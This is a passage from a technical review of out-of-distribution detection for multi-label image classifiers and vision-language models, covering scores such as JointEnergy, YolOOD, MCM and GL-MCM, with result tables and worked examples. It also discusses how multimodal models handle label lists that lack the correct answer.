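Wang and colleagues tested the scores on three multi-label collections: MS-COCO, PASCAL-VOC, which has 20 labels for everyday objects, and NUS-WIDE, which has 81 labels that include scenes and general concepts. They trained a DenseNet, a standard convolutional network, for each collection, starting with a version pretrained on ImageNet. The OOD images for MS-COCO and PASCAL-VOC came from 20 categories in a larger version of ImageNet, including dolphins, octopuses, sunflowers, croissants and turmeric. They used a different set of 20 categories for NUS-WIDE because its labels already cover animals and plants in general.

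| FPR95 (%) | MS-COCO | PASCAL-VOC | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.9 | 74.1 | 88.5 |
| MaxLogit | 43.5 | 45.1 | 56.5 |
| JointEnergy | 33.5 | 41.0 | 49.0 |
| Sum of the sigmoids | 45.0 | 38.6 | 50.8 |
| Sum of the raw logits | 95.5 | 87.2 | 96.5 |

JointEnergy beats MaxLogit on all three, by ten points on MS-COCO. It still accepts at least a third of the images it should reject.

Summing the raw logits is nearly useless, because most of the sum comes from absent labels. Suppose a dog photograph has a logit of 4 for dog and −6 for each of the other 79 labels, which sum to −470. An OOD image with a logit of −4 for all 80 labels gets −320. A higher sum is meant to indicate an ID image, so the OOD image is rated more likely to be ID than the dog photograph. JointEnergy largely avoids this because its terms shrink towards zero for strongly negative logits.

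The substantial advantage that Wang and colleagues report for JointEnergy over summed sigmoids holds on MS-COCO but only partly on PASCAL-VOC. There, summed sigmoids have a better (lower) FPR95 but a worse AUROC (0.865 against 0.911), so the better choice depends on where the user sets the threshold.

One pair of test photographs shows JointEnergy working as intended. The ID photograph contains a dog, a car, a chair and a person, and the OOD photograph strongly activates only "bird". The ID photograph should score higher, but its reported MaxLogit score is lower (1.63 against 2.14). Its JointEnergy score is higher (3.23 against 2.19). The MaxLogit figures are probably the largest single terms of JointEnergy rather than logits, since a logit of 2.14 would alone contribute 2.25, more than the reported total of 2.19. MaxLogit would rank the two photographs in the same order either way.

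### Six weak matches against one clear object

The argument for JointEnergy assumes that unlisted objects leave the labels inactive. Several unlisted objects in one scene might instead activate several labels weakly. Consider a classifier with 80 labels and an image of several unlisted objects that puts six labels at a logit of 0 and the other 74 at −6. Its JointEnergy is

$$6\log(1+e^{0}) + 74\log(1+e^{-6}) = 4.16 + 0.18 = 4.34$$

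An image of one listed object, with its label at 4 and the other 79 at −6, gets

$$\log(1+e^{4}) + 79\log(1+e^{-6}) = 4.02 + 0.20 = 4.21$$

JointEnergy wrongly ranks the OOD image above the ID image. MaxLogit and MSP both rank them correctly. MaxLogit gives the OOD image 0 and the ID image 4, while MSP gives them 0.16 and 0.996.

The mistake comes from assuming that the labels are independent. Under that assumption, six sigmoids of 0.5 give a 1 in 64 chance that all six labels are absent, which would be strong evidence for a listed object. But in an OOD image all six are false alarms, and they may share a cause, such as fur or a grassy background. In this example, at least six labels must have logits of 0 to outscore the listed object, since five would give only 3.65.

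Weak activity across the whole list can have the same effect. An image where all 80 labels have a logit of −3 (a probability of about 5%) scores 3.89, even though no label comes close to matching. With 1,000 labels, raising every absent label from −6 to −5 adds 4.24 to the score, more than a clearly visible dog adds. JointEnergy is therefore riskier for a list as long as ImageNet's than for the 20 labels of PASCAL-VOC.

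Real errors follow this pattern, even when each image contains one unlisted category. Aguilar, Raducanu and Radeva (2025), in *Multi-label out-of-distribution detection via evidential learning*, looked at OOD images that JointEnergy wrongly accepted when the listed labels came from MS-COCO. Most of their examples activated more than one label. They suggest that similar-looking animals or shared backgrounds such as sky, grass and sea could be the cause.

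One remedy gives each label two outputs, $\alpha$ for evidence that the object is present and $\beta$ for evidence that it is absent. The label's probability is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A probability of 0.5 can then come from little evidence on either side or strong evidence on both, two cases that a single logit of 0 can't distinguish. In one out-of-distribution example, the network produced evidence both for and against the same four labels. For in-distribution images, the evidence against a label tended to be near zero when the evidence for it was high.

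The improvement was small. Averaged over five training runs, FPR95 fell from 38.8% with JointEnergy to 37.2% on MS-COCO, from 41.8% to 40.3% on PASCAL-VOC, and from 46.3% to 46.2% on NUS-WIDE. Aguilar and colleagues computed JointEnergy from the logits of their two-output network, so it's unclear whether an ordinary sigmoid network would have done better or worse.

### Test images with several unlisted categories

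Zolfi and colleagues objected that each out-of-distribution image in these tests belonged to only one category, which they called an oversimplified setup for multi-label classifiers. For the 2024 version of their paper, they built two test sets from collections whose images can have several labels.

The first, Objects365out, has 11,669 photographs from Objects365, a large object detection collection. According to the supplement by Zolfi and colleagues, it covers 241 unlisted categories, most commonly lamps, street lights, storage boxes, picture frames and cabinets. The second, NUS-WIDEout, has 13,149 photographs and 54 categories, many of them scenery, such as beach, clouds, ocean and sunset. A photograph of a beach at sunset has several unlisted labels, but it is a different kind of test from a photograph of separate objects such as a lamp, a tomato and an octopus.

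Both sets depend on the original annotations to exclude listed objects, so a missing annotation can leave an ID image among the OOD ones. This is a particular risk in NUS-WIDEout because its categories include harbor, sports and police, and photographs of these often show boats or people, which are on the label lists in the tests.

Zolfi and colleagues also made an in-distribution (ID) collection, Objects365in, with 20 common categories such as person, chair, car and dog. They used it alongside PASCAL-VOC and MS-COCO.

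### How YolOOD scores a scene

Their own method, YolOOD, adapts the object detector YOLO. A detector has to find listed objects among everything else in a photograph, so it learns to ignore the rest. YOLO does this partly through an objectness score, which estimates how likely a given part of the image is to contain an object of interest. YolOOD keeps this score but drops the box coordinates, since a classifier doesn't need to locate objects.

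It computes a score in these steps:

1. The network divides the image into three grids. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels, they have 20 by 20, 40 by 40 and 80 by 80 cells. The coarse grid suits large objects and the fine grid small ones.
2. Each cell produces one objectness logit and one logit per label. Sigmoids turn all of them into values between 0 and 1.
3. In each cell, the network multiplies the objectness value by each label's value. A label then scores highly only if the cell seems to contain a listed object and that label fits.
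4. For each label, the network takes the highest product in each grid and adds the three results.
5. The highest total over all the labels is the image's score. The detector rejects the image if the score is below a threshold.

With $o_c$ for the objectness logit of cell $c$ and $z_{c,n}$ for its logit for label $n$, the score is

$$\max_n \sum_{g=1}^{3} \max_{c \in \text{grid } g} \sigma(o_c)\,\sigma(z_{c,n})$$

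and lies between 0 and 3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lamp gets 0.7 for dog but an objectness of only 0.05 in every grid. Its products are 0.035 and its total is 0.105. A real dog with 0.95 for dog and an objectness of 0.9 gets 2.565.

The network learns objectness from boxes that people drew around listed objects in the training photographs. Cells near the middle of a box have a target of 1, and all others have a target of 0, including those that cover an unlisted object such as a lamp. Ordinary YOLO gives a target of 1 only to the cell at the object's center. Zolfi and colleagues tried 165 ways of widening this area and chose a different size for each grid: in the coarse grid, only the central cell; in the middle grid, a rectangle one tenth as wide and high as the box; and in the fine grid, a rectangle half as wide and high as the box. They did not use the full box because its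 corners often contain background. The label outputs learn only from cells with an objectness target of 1.

This score uses only the best label, so weak matches to different labels can't add up. But more unlisted objects still mean more chances for a false alarm. If each object independently has a 10% chance of pushing the score over the threshold, the chance that at least one of three objects does so is about 27%.

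### Results on the new test sets

For a fair comparison, Zolfi and colleagues computed the other scores from an ordinary multi-label classifier of about the same size, built on the same YOLO backbone. They trained one version of YolOOD with boxes drawn by people and another with boxes from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description. The results are averages over five training runs.

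| FPR95 (%) by label list | Objects365out: PASCAL-VOC | Objects365out: MS-COCO | Objects365out: Objects365in | NUS-WIDEout: PASCAL-VOC | NUS-WIDEout: MS-COCO | NUS-WIDEout: Objects365in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 50.8 | 46.3 | 65.2 | 47.3 | 40.9 | 78.1 |
| MaxLogit | 28.9 | 16.4 | 30.0 | 23.6 | 12.2 | 38.1 |
| JointEnergy | 27.9 | 14.8 | 23.1 | 20.2 | 8.3 | 24.5 |
| Ordinary YOLO detector | 40.6 | 20.0 | 28.6 | 29.9 | 7.2 | 18.0 |
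| YolOOD, automatic boxes | 18.4 | 11.7 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 7.6 | 12.2 |
| YolOOD, human boxes | 16.4 | 11.5 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 4.4 | 9.5 |

With human boxes, YolOOD has the lowest FPR95 in every column. Its lead on Objects365out with PASCAL-VOC labels is far larger than the variation between training runs, which was 0.7 points for YolOOD and 1.3 for JointEnergy. The one-point difference between JointEnergy and MaxLogit in that column could easily be due to chance.

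The ordinary detector does worse than MaxLogit on both test sets with PASCAL-VOC labels, so knowing where objects are isn't enough to detect OOD images. It gives low scores to OOD images but often fails to give high scores to ID images. Zolfi and colleagues suspect that its training focuses too much on box coordinates and that it learns too little about what objects look like from one central cell per object.

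YolOOD also has an advantage on Objects365out. Lamps, cabinets and picture frames are common in everyday photographs, so many almost certainly appeared in the background of the training images, where their objectness target was 0. The result may therefore be closer to Bisgin and colleagues' tests on unlisted categories seen in training than to their tests on unseen ones. An octopus might be harder to reject if none appeared in the training images.

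The method labels images somewhat less accurately than the ordinary classifier. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a classifier ranks the images that contain each label above those that don't. On MS-COCO, mAP was 81.8% for the ordinary classifier, 79.0% for YolOOD, and 76.8% for YolOOD with automatic boxes. Both networks started from weights already trained to detect the MS-COCO objects, so the low error rates in the MS-COCO columns may not carry over to a new label list.

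A side experiment by Zolfi and colleagues bears directly on the 80-label example. When they summed YolOOD's totals over all labels instead of taking the highest, FPR95 on Objects365out rose from 16.4% to 37.3% with PASCAL-VOC labels and from 11.5% to 41.3% with MS-COCO labels. But when they multiplied the three grids' results instead of adding them, summing over labels made little difference. Multiplication reduces weak matches to almost zero, since 0.1 in each grid becomes 0.001 instead of 0.3. This suggests that the increase in FPR95 comes from many small values adding up across labels.

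Summing can even help when the individual terms suppress weak matches. A version of JointEnergy that uses YolOOD's objectness and label logits reduced FPR95 on Objects365out from 11.5% to 7.1% with MS-COCO labels, but was slightly worse with PASCAL-VOC labels, at 17.4%.

### Do several unlisted objects make detection harder?

Neither the paper by Zolfi and colleagues nor its supplement compares OOD images that have one unlisted category with OOD images that have several. The team didn't run the older single-category images through its networks or split the new images by how many unlisted objects they show.

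With MS-COCO labels, JointEnergy's FPR95 was 33.5% on the single-category images in Wang and colleagues' paper and 14.8% on Objects365out in Zolfi and colleagues' paper. This difference doesn't show that extra unlisted objects make rejection easier, because the papers also used different unlisted categories and different networks. Wang and colleagues' network worked with images of 256 by 256 pixels, while Zolfi and colleagues' used 640 by 640 and had already learned to detect MS-COCO objects.

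JointEnergy's lead over MaxLogit is a slightly better clue, because within each study both scores come from the same network. If weak matches add up in scenes with several unlisted objects, the lead should shrink there. It was 10.1 points with MS-COCO labels and 4.1 with PASCAL-VOC labels on Wang and colleagues' single-category images, but 1.6 and 1.0 on Objects365out. In the 2022 version by Zolfi and colleagues, which drew on 20 common unlisted categories from Objects365, JointEnergy was slightly worse than MaxLogit, at 40.6% against 39.6% with MS-COCO labels and 43.4% against 43.3% with PASCAL-VOC labels (lower is better).

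This fits the 80-label example, but not other results. With Objects365in labels, JointEnergy led by 6.8 points on Objects365out and by 13.6 on NUS-WIDEout. The 2022 version also included photographs of litter, with unlisted categories such as cartons and straws, where JointEnergy led by nearly three points. Weak matches probably do add up, but they don't usually outweigh the benefit of counting several listed objects.

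A direct test would need no new photographs, because Objects365 already has a box and a category for each annotated object. Researchers could group the OOD images by their number of unlisted categories and compute FPR95 for each group. They would have to match the groups by category, or a difference between lamps and fish could look like an effect of the number of objects.

### Later scores and training methods

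Most later methods try to improve on JointEnergy. According to Aguilar and colleagues, a 2022 method by Wang, Huang and colleagues discards labels with low confidence, counts how often the remaining labels occur together, and uses the counts as weights in the final score. The first step might help with the 80-label example by removing all six weak labels. The weights could also separate a plausible set, such as dog, car, chair and person, from a set of look-alike animals that rarely appear in the same photograph. However, the method would probably give lower scores to real but unusual combinations, such as an elephant in a kitchen.

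Mei and colleagues changed the network instead of the score. Their method, SNoJoE, applies spectral normalization to the early layers, dividing each layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch a difference between two inputs. This is meant to keep different images apart in the features, so that an octopus isn't represented like a dog, but the normalization alone doesn't guarantee it. If each of $m$ blocks adds a change that stretches differences by at most $a$, the distance between two images after those blocks is at least $(1-a)^m$ times the original distance. Dividing by the largest stretch ensures only that $a$ is no more than 1, and at $a = 1$ this lower limit is zero.

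With PASCAL-VOC labels, SNoJoE reduced FPR95 from 32.0% to 28.5% on the usual 20 categories and from 10.9% to 5.0% on close-up photographs of textures. Most of the second reduction, which Mei and colleagues give as 54%, didn't come from spectral normalization, since their own network already reached 6.2% without it. The method also depends heavily on how many layers are normalized. Normalizing only the first seven raised FPR95 on the 20 categories to 48.2%, compared with 31.4% when none were normalized. In a 2025 journal version, Mei and colleagues report reductions of 11% and 43% on the same two kinds of OOD image with MS-COCO labels.

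In *EDGE*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that JointEnergy tends to reject ID images whose only listed objects are rare in the training data. The classifier gives those objects lower logits, which makes the images harder to distinguish from OOD images. Three training losses designed for rare labels made OOD detection much worse. On texture images with MS-COCO labels, FPR95 was 33.8% with the ordinary sigmoid loss and between 81% and 100% with the other three, although all four classifiers labelled listed objects about equally well (mAP of 73% to 75%).

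EDGE trains on outlier images as well. One part of its loss pushes every sigmoid towards zero on outliers. Another compares the JointEnergy of an outlier, $J_{\text{out}}$, with the average for the $k$ lowest-scoring ID images, $J_{\text{low}}$:

$$\max(0,\; J_{\text{out}} - J_{\text{low}} + m)$$

The loss is zero once the outlier scores at least $m$ below those ID images, so training concentrates on the ID images most at risk of rejection. With MS-COCO labels, this reduced FPR95 from 7.2% to 3.1% on textures and from 26.1% to 18.5% on iSUN, a set of scene photographs, while mAP fell by only 0.3 points. Both parts were necessary to maintain mAP, which dropped to 58.0% without the first and to 68.2% without the second.

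An older way of training on outliers made JointEnergy much worse, with an FPR95 of 60.3% on textures. The same network reached 9.4% when Sun and colleagues used only the largest term of the sum. They attribute the difference to the older method's origin in multiclass classification, which relies on the highest logit. If the method trained the network to give outliers equal softmax probabilities, as the original version does, it pushed the logits to be equal but did not constrain their overall level. Eighty equal logits of −1 would give a JointEnergy of 25, about six times the score of a clearly visible dog.

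These later tests mostly returned to simpler OOD images. Aguilar and colleagues took theirs from ImageNet, as Wang and colleagues did, Mei and colleagues used the 20 categories and textures, and Sun and colleagues defined an OOD image as one with a single label. In *CMOOD*, Liu, Nian and colleagues (2024) switched to a vision-language model that needs no further training and reported an average AUROC of about 0.95 on PASCAL-VOC and MS-COCO.

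### Unlisted objects beside listed ones

All these benchmarks count an image of a listed dog and an unlisted lamp as ID, so a detector scores well by accepting it. In multi-label open set recognition, the classifier must also flag the lamp, and scores designed to find any listed object are poorly suited to this. For example, in a classifier with 80 labels, an image of a dog alone might have a dog logit of 4 and a JointEnergy of 4.21. If unlisted objects beside the dog raise six other labels to a logit of 0, JointEnergy rises to 8.36, making the image look even more ID. MaxLogit stays at 4 in both cases, so it doesn't reveal the unlisted objects either.

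Measuring the evidence for and against each label separately might reveal more than either score. Aguilar and colleagues based their two-output design on *Open Set Action Recognition via Multi-Label Evidential Learning* (2023), which applies it to actions instead of objects. But their score combines the evidence from all labels into one number for the whole image, so a clearly visible dog could still hide the conflicting evidence that a lamp produces.

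YolOOD avoids that problem by examining the image cell by cell, but its training sets the objectness target to 0 for both an unlisted lamp and a bare wall. A low value could therefore mean either an unlisted object or no object. A detector that reports unlisted objects would need to learn the difference, for example from training photographs in which people have drawn boxes around the lamps as well as the dogs.

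## Tests of models that read their labels as text

An ordinary classifier learns its label list in training, so adding a label such as "octopus" means retraining at least the last layer. Vision-language models and multimodal language models take the list as text when they are used, so a user can add a label by typing it. The list still limits the answer. CLIP, for example, matches an image to the label text that fits best. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, give the example of a tree that gets the label "bird" because "tree" isn't on the list.

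### Matching an image to label texts

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a row of numbers) and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. CLIP's developers trained both on 400 million images with captions, so that the vectors of an image and its caption point in similar directions. If the label list is dog, cat and car, the user gives the text network "this is a photo of a dog" and the corresponding sentences for cat and car. The match $s_i$ between the image and label $i$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

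Ming and colleagues turn these matches into an acceptance score called maximum concept matching, or MCM:

$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is 1 in most of the experiments. MCM needs only the label names, not training images or examples of unlisted objects.

The formula looks like MSP, but the score behaves differently because cosines vary so little. Suppose one of 60 labels matches an image at a cosine of 0.30 and the other 59 at 0.20. MCM is then 0.0184, barely above the 0.0167 that each label would get in an equal split. If a second label also matches at 0.30, because the photograph shows a dog and a cat, MCM is still 0.0184. With a temperature of 0.01, common when CLIP is used as a classifier, the second animal would cut the score from 0.997 to 0.499. Having two listed objects in an image therefore barely lowers its MCM.

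How well such a model rejects out-of-distribution (OOD) images depends heavily on the list. Ming and colleagues measured FPR95, the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images. Averaged over four collections of plants, scenes and textures, it was 0.1% for a list of car models, 1.9% for 101 dishes and 32.6% for 100 ImageNet categories. A fern is easy to tell from a car, but a broad list includes something that vaguely resembles almost any picture.

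### A listed object among unlisted ones

Unlisted objects are a bigger problem for MCM than extra listed ones. CLIP's image network combines the regions of a scene into one vector by attention pooling, with weights that depend only on the image. CLIP compares this vector with the label texts only after pooling, so a lamp contributes to the vector even if every label on the list is an animal.

A simplified case shows how this dilutes the listed object. Suppose that a dog and $n$ unlisted objects have vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, that pooling weights them equally, and that the unlisted objects don't match "dog" at all. The image's match to "dog" is then the match for the dog alone divided by $\sqrt{n+1}$. If the dog alone matches at 0.30, the match falls to 0.21 with a lamp added, and to 0.15 with a lamp, a tomato and an octopus. Real CLIP vectors are not at right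 angles, so these figures probably exaggerate the effect.

Miyai and colleagues designed GL-MCM to recover the listed object. Their usual version of CLIP divides the image into 14 by 14 regions. They skip the pooling step and project each region's features directly into the space of the label texts, which gives every region $r$ its own match $s_{r,i}$ with every label $i$. The regional score is the best result anywhere in the image, and GL-MCM adds it to MCM with a weight $\lambda$:

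$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}} = S_{\text{MCM}} + \lambda \max_{r,\,i} \frac{e^{s_{r,i}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{r,j}/\tau}}$$

Each test image contained objects from exactly one listed category and at least one unlisted category. The test used 5,000 images from MS-COCO, with 60 of its categories listed and 20 unlisted, and 1,000 from PASCAL-VOC, with 14 listed and 6 unlisted. The person category was unlisted in both. The table gives FPR95 for each label list, with $\lambda = 1$.

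| OOD images (FPR95, %) | MS-COCO list: MCM | Regional score alone | GL-MCM | PASCAL-VOC list: MCM | Regional score alone | GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 64.4 | 41.8 | 34.7 | 8.2 | 27.7 | 4.2 |
| SUN (scenes) | 84.2 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 28.6 | 44.2 | 23.1 |
| Textures | 65.1 | 85.7 | 72.1 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 43.0 |
| ImageNet-22K | 78.5 | 75.5 | 70.7 | 51.4 | 54.1 | 41.0 |
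| The other multi-object collection | 77.6 | 72.0 | 71.6 | 54.5 | 57.0 | 44.3 |
| Average | 74.0 | 65.3 | 62.2 | 38.9 | 48.7 | 31.1 |

The regional score clearly helps, but detection is still poor, with 62% of the images that should be rejected being accepted. Much of the improvement is for objects that usually appear with others. At thresholds where both methods accepted about the same number of OOD images, GL-MCM accepted 412 of the MS-COCO traffic-light photographs and MCM accepted 279.

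The row with the other multi-object collection comes closest to a scene with several unlisted objects. With the MS-COCO list, GL-MCM improved FPR95 by only 6 points on that collection, compared with 30 points on plants, possibly because each extra object adds another chance of an accidental match in the regional score. But the PASCAL-VOC list doesn't show the same pattern, and the OOD collections differ in much more than their number of objects.

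Miyai and colleagues also tested images with several listed categories alongside unlisted ones. Average FPR95 on MS-COCO was 62.3% with MCM and 45.0% with GL-MCM. Both figures are lower than for images with one listed category, as expected if more listed objects mean more chances of a correct match.

### Choosing lambda

Miyai and colleagues use $\lambda = 0.5$ for ImageNet, where the listed object usually dominates the picture, and $\lambda = 1$ for the two multi-object collections. Two of their ImageNet photographs show the effect of this choice. A cradle takes up a small part of one, and a jacamar, a tropical bird, fills much of the other. Used by itself, MCM rejects the cradle, while the regional score rejects the jacamar. GL-MCM accepts both, but the jacamar scores higher at $\lambda = 0.5$ and the cradle at $\lambda = 1$.

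The best value of $\lambda$ therefore depends on which images the user wants. Someone searching camera-trap photographs for any sign of a bird would want a high $\lambda$, while someone collecting clean product photographs of cradles would want a low one. A benchmark can't determine the best value for every user, because its correct answers already depend on a decision about whether a small cradle in a cluttered room should count.

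A high $\lambda$ can also make the detector accept images it should reject. With 196 regions and 1,000 ImageNet labels, the regional score is the largest of 196,000 numbers, so one patch that resembles a label is enough to accept an image. On ImageNet, the regional score alone had an average FPR95 of 73.6%, compared with 42.7% for MCM, and it accepted 92.4% of texture images. With the MS-COCO list, adding the regional score raised the share of texture images accepted from 65.1% to 72.1%. A close-up of stripes might match "zebra", though Miyai and colleagues don't establish the cause.

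The harm doesn't occur in every test. GL-MCM improved results on textures with the PASCAL-VOC list. It also lowered FPR95 on ImageNet from 60.0% to 46.1% when CLIP used a convolutional network, ResNet-50, instead of a transformer. Better regional features help too. When Miyai and colleagues took these features from SAN, a model built to locate objects from text, average FPR95 with the PASCAL-VOC list fell from 31.1% to 16.3%.

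### Judging each object separately

GL-MCM gives one answer for the whole image, so it can accept a photograph of a dog and a lamp without indicating that the lamp is there. *RUNA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a separate answer for each object, so it can accept the dog and reject the lamp. An ordinary object detector first draws boxes and assigns each one a listed label. One copy of CLIP's image network then encodes the crop inside a box, and another encodes the whole scene. RUNA adds the two results with fixed weights, finds the listed label that best matches the sum, and rejects the object if that match is too weak.

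The whole scene supplies context that a crop lacks, which can help distinguish categories that look alike. It could also cause errors in images with objects from different categories, because the scene vector for a lamp beside a dog partly represents the dog.

| Label list | Source of unlisted objects | MCM, FPR95 (%) | RUNA, FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-100K (driving) | OpenImages | 45.4 | 10.0 |
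| BDD-100K (driving) | MS-COCO | 53.8 | 16.9 |
| PASCAL-VOC | OpenImages | 48.7 | 26.1 |
| PASCAL-VOC | MS-COCO | 50.4 | 30.7 |

The comparison favours RUNA somewhat, since Zhang and colleagues adjusted its last image layer on ten examples of each listed category, whereas MCM needs no training. An earlier object-level method, SAFE, did better in one of the four tests, with 20.4% for PASCAL-VOC labels and OpenImages objects. The unlisted objects also came from separate collections with no listed categories, so the results don't directly show how well RUNA separates a listed dog from an unlisted lamp in the same photograph. RUNA also judges only the objects that the detector has boxed, so it can't reject a lamp that the detector misses.

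RUNA uses the highest raw match without a softmax, because Zhang and colleagues found that MCM barely separated listed from unlisted objects. For whole images, however, Miyai and colleagues found that replacing the softmax in GL-MCM with raw matches worsened FPR95 on ImageNet from 35.3% to 53.1%. Neither score is always better, so a user would have to test both on the intended label list.

### Adding unlisted names to the list

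Since the labels are text, a user can also add names of things that should be rejected. These names work like a background class but require no training images. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a multimodal language model to generate them. To get names of objects that resemble the listed ones, it gives the model a typical image of each listed category. This method kept the suggestions too close to the list when more distant objects were needed, so for those an image generator first produces a picture of something unlike the list, and the model generates names from that picture.

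With $K$ listed labels and $L$ added names, the score is

$$S = \max_{i \le K} p_i - \beta \max_{K < k \le K+L} p_k$$

where $p$ is the softmax over all $K+L$ texts and $\beta$ is 0.25. An octopus loses points if "octopus" is among the added names.

Across four specialised lists (birds, cars, food and pets), average FPR95 fell from 5.8% with MCM to 1.4% with twelve added names per label. But MaxLogit, which scores an image by its highest raw match, reached 1.6% without added names. Adding names may be more useful for particular lists, such as food, where FPR95 was 1.1% with added names and 1.9% with MaxLogit.

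The subtraction creates the same conflict for mixed images as a background class does. If "lamp" is one of the added names, a lamp beside a dog lowers the image's score, even though the detector should accept the image. Xu and colleagues didn't test such images separately.

### Answers from outside the list

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a multimodal language model can give an answer that isn't on its label list. Kisel and colleagues tested four such models: GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and three with downloadable weights. The prompt listed all 1,000 ImageNet labels and told the model to return exactly one, the label that best described the main object, with no option to abstain. The models still sometimes gave answers that weren't on the list.

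| | GPT-4o | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answers outside the list (%)** | | | | |
| Images with one valid label | 4.0 | 0.8 | 9.3 | 24.1 |
| Images with several valid labels | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 29.0 |
| Images with no listed object | 16.4 | 2.5 | 24.2 | 42.5 |
| **Accuracy (%)** | | | | |
| Closed list, answers taken as given | 81.3 | 72.4 | 71.4 | 52.8 |
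| Closed list, outside answers mapped to the nearest label | 82.4 | 72.6 | 74.4 | 62.8 |
| Open question, all answers mapped | 77.6 | 68.2 | 76.7 | 70.6 |

All four models answered outside the list most often when the image contained nothing on it, but GPT-4o still gave a listed label for 84% of those images, and InternVL3.5 for more than 97%. Being able to name unlisted objects does little to prevent wrong labels if the model usually follows the instruction to pick from the list.

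An answer from outside the list is also weak evidence that an image is OOD, because most images contain a listed object. GPT-4o gave such an answer 1,647 times, and only 220 of those images (13%) had no listed object. A system that treated every such answer as a rejection would wrongly reject the other 87%.

Kisel and colleagues map answers that are not on the list to labels that are. A text network turns each answer and all 1,000 labels into vectors, and the nearest label replaces the answer. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy by ten points but GPT-4o's by only one. They report that 33.6% of GPT-4o's unlisted answers ended up correct, but that figure includes 220 answers on images with no listed object, which their scoring rule always counts as correct. The mapping found a valid label for 334 of the remaining 1,427 answers, or 23.4%.

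Whether an answer outside the label list is an error depends on why the model gave it. About 35% of GPT-4o's outside answers consisted of words from a listed name, such as part of a longer label. These are mostly formatting mistakes, and mapping them to the listed labels is a sensible fix. Another 3% were older ImageNet names for listed categories. In about 6%, the model abstained with a reply like "I don't know", although that option was not offered.

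Kisel and colleagues count the remaining 55% as wrong, but these can include correct descriptions. GPT-4o answered "seagull", which isn't an ImageNet label, for a photograph that annotators had labeled "albatross" and "mountain". Kisel and colleagues use this photograph to show how a fixed list forces a label onto an unlisted object. For a photograph of a dog and a lamp, "lamp" would also be true, but it would fail the task because "dog" is on the list. For a photograph of a lamp alone, "lamp" would be the most useful answer, and mapping it to the nearest listed label would turn a correct answer into a false one.

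The existing labels can't show how often each of these happens, because ImageNet's annotators recorded only listed objects. Someone would have to check whether each answer outside the label list names something in the picture.

The prompt's limit of one label is a separate restriction. In a second experiment, Kisel and colleagues asked GPT-4o for every listed label that applied to images whose official label their annotators had rejected. Annotators then reviewed these images again, with the model's answer shown among several anonymous suggestions. In about half the cases, they adopted the model's answer alone or added it to the existing labels. The model could therefore find valid labels that trained people had missed, although seeing its suggestions may have influenced the annotators.

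### Removing the right answer

A multiple-choice question is a very short label list, and Kisel and colleagues accidentally tested what happens when no option is right. They gave GPT-4o four options for each of 625 images: the official ImageNet label and three random labels that didn't apply. According to their new annotations, the official label was wrong for 55 of the images, and another 33 had no listed object, so 88 questions had no valid option. GPT-4o chose the official label for 99.6% of all 625 images, so it must have chosen an invalid label in at least 85 of the 88 cases. However, the official label was often close to correct, and the prompt allowed only A, B, C or D.

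Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, tested this deliberately. They made image questions from an existing benchmark unanswerable in three ways: they removed the correct option from 820, replaced the options in 919 with those from an unrelated question, and paired 356 with the wrong image. On their main measure, dual accuracy, a model scores only if it answers the original question correctly and also declines the unanswerable version, so a model that always declines scores zero. The table covers the questions with the correct option removed.

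| Dual accuracy (%) | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT-34B | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of declining | 0.6 | 53.2 | 49.0 |
| "None of the above" added as an option | 38.8 | 29.9 | 50.5 |
| Instruction to answer "none of the above" if no option is correct | 37.1 | 55.2 | 56.1 |
| For comparison: accuracy on the original questions | 74.4 | 84.3 | 80.0 |

Offering a "none of the above" option greatly improved LLaVA-1.5's performance but hurt that of LLaVA-NeXT-34B, which did better when it could object in its own words. GPT-4V rejected unrelated options more reliably than plausible ones, and its dual accuracy was 65.6% when "none of the above" was available. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the exact scores are now mainly of historical interest.

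Newer models still have this weakness, at least those small enough to run on one graphics card. Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues tested eight such models on 9,161 photographs of crops, weeds, pests and plant diseases (*Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*, 2025). Each question listed up to four categories, then "None of the above" and "I don't know". They left the correct category out of 30% of the questions. When the remaining options were plausible, such as other diseases of the same crop, most models picked a wrong disease more often than "None of the above".

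The models rejected the list more often when it contained implausible options, such as diseases of other crops. This happened even when the correct answer was on the list, so the models declined more often without getting better at distinguishing lists that lacked the correct answer from lists that included it.

Ranario and colleagues also show how much the design of such a test affects its result. If $w$ is the share of questions with the correct category withheld, overall accuracy is

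$$(1-w) \times \text{accuracy when listed} + w \times \text{accuracy when withheld}$$

Moving $w$ from 30% to 10% or 50% changed a model's accuracy by up to 7.7 points and reordered the top models, although the models' answers stayed the same. For a 20-point shift in $w$ to change a model's score by 7.7 points, its two accuracies must be about 38 points apart. A single score hides this gap and is of little use to a farmer whose plants have unlisted diseases more or less often than the benchmark's.

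The wording of the options also matters. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) used photographs of dog breeds and bird species, replaced the correct option with "None of the above", and left three wrong ones. When the options didn't include category names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "None of the above" for only 3.2% of the birds and 3.8% of the dogs. Guessing would give 25%, so the model was biased against that option. InternVL2.5-8B chose it for 17.7% of the birds and 33.5% of the dogs.

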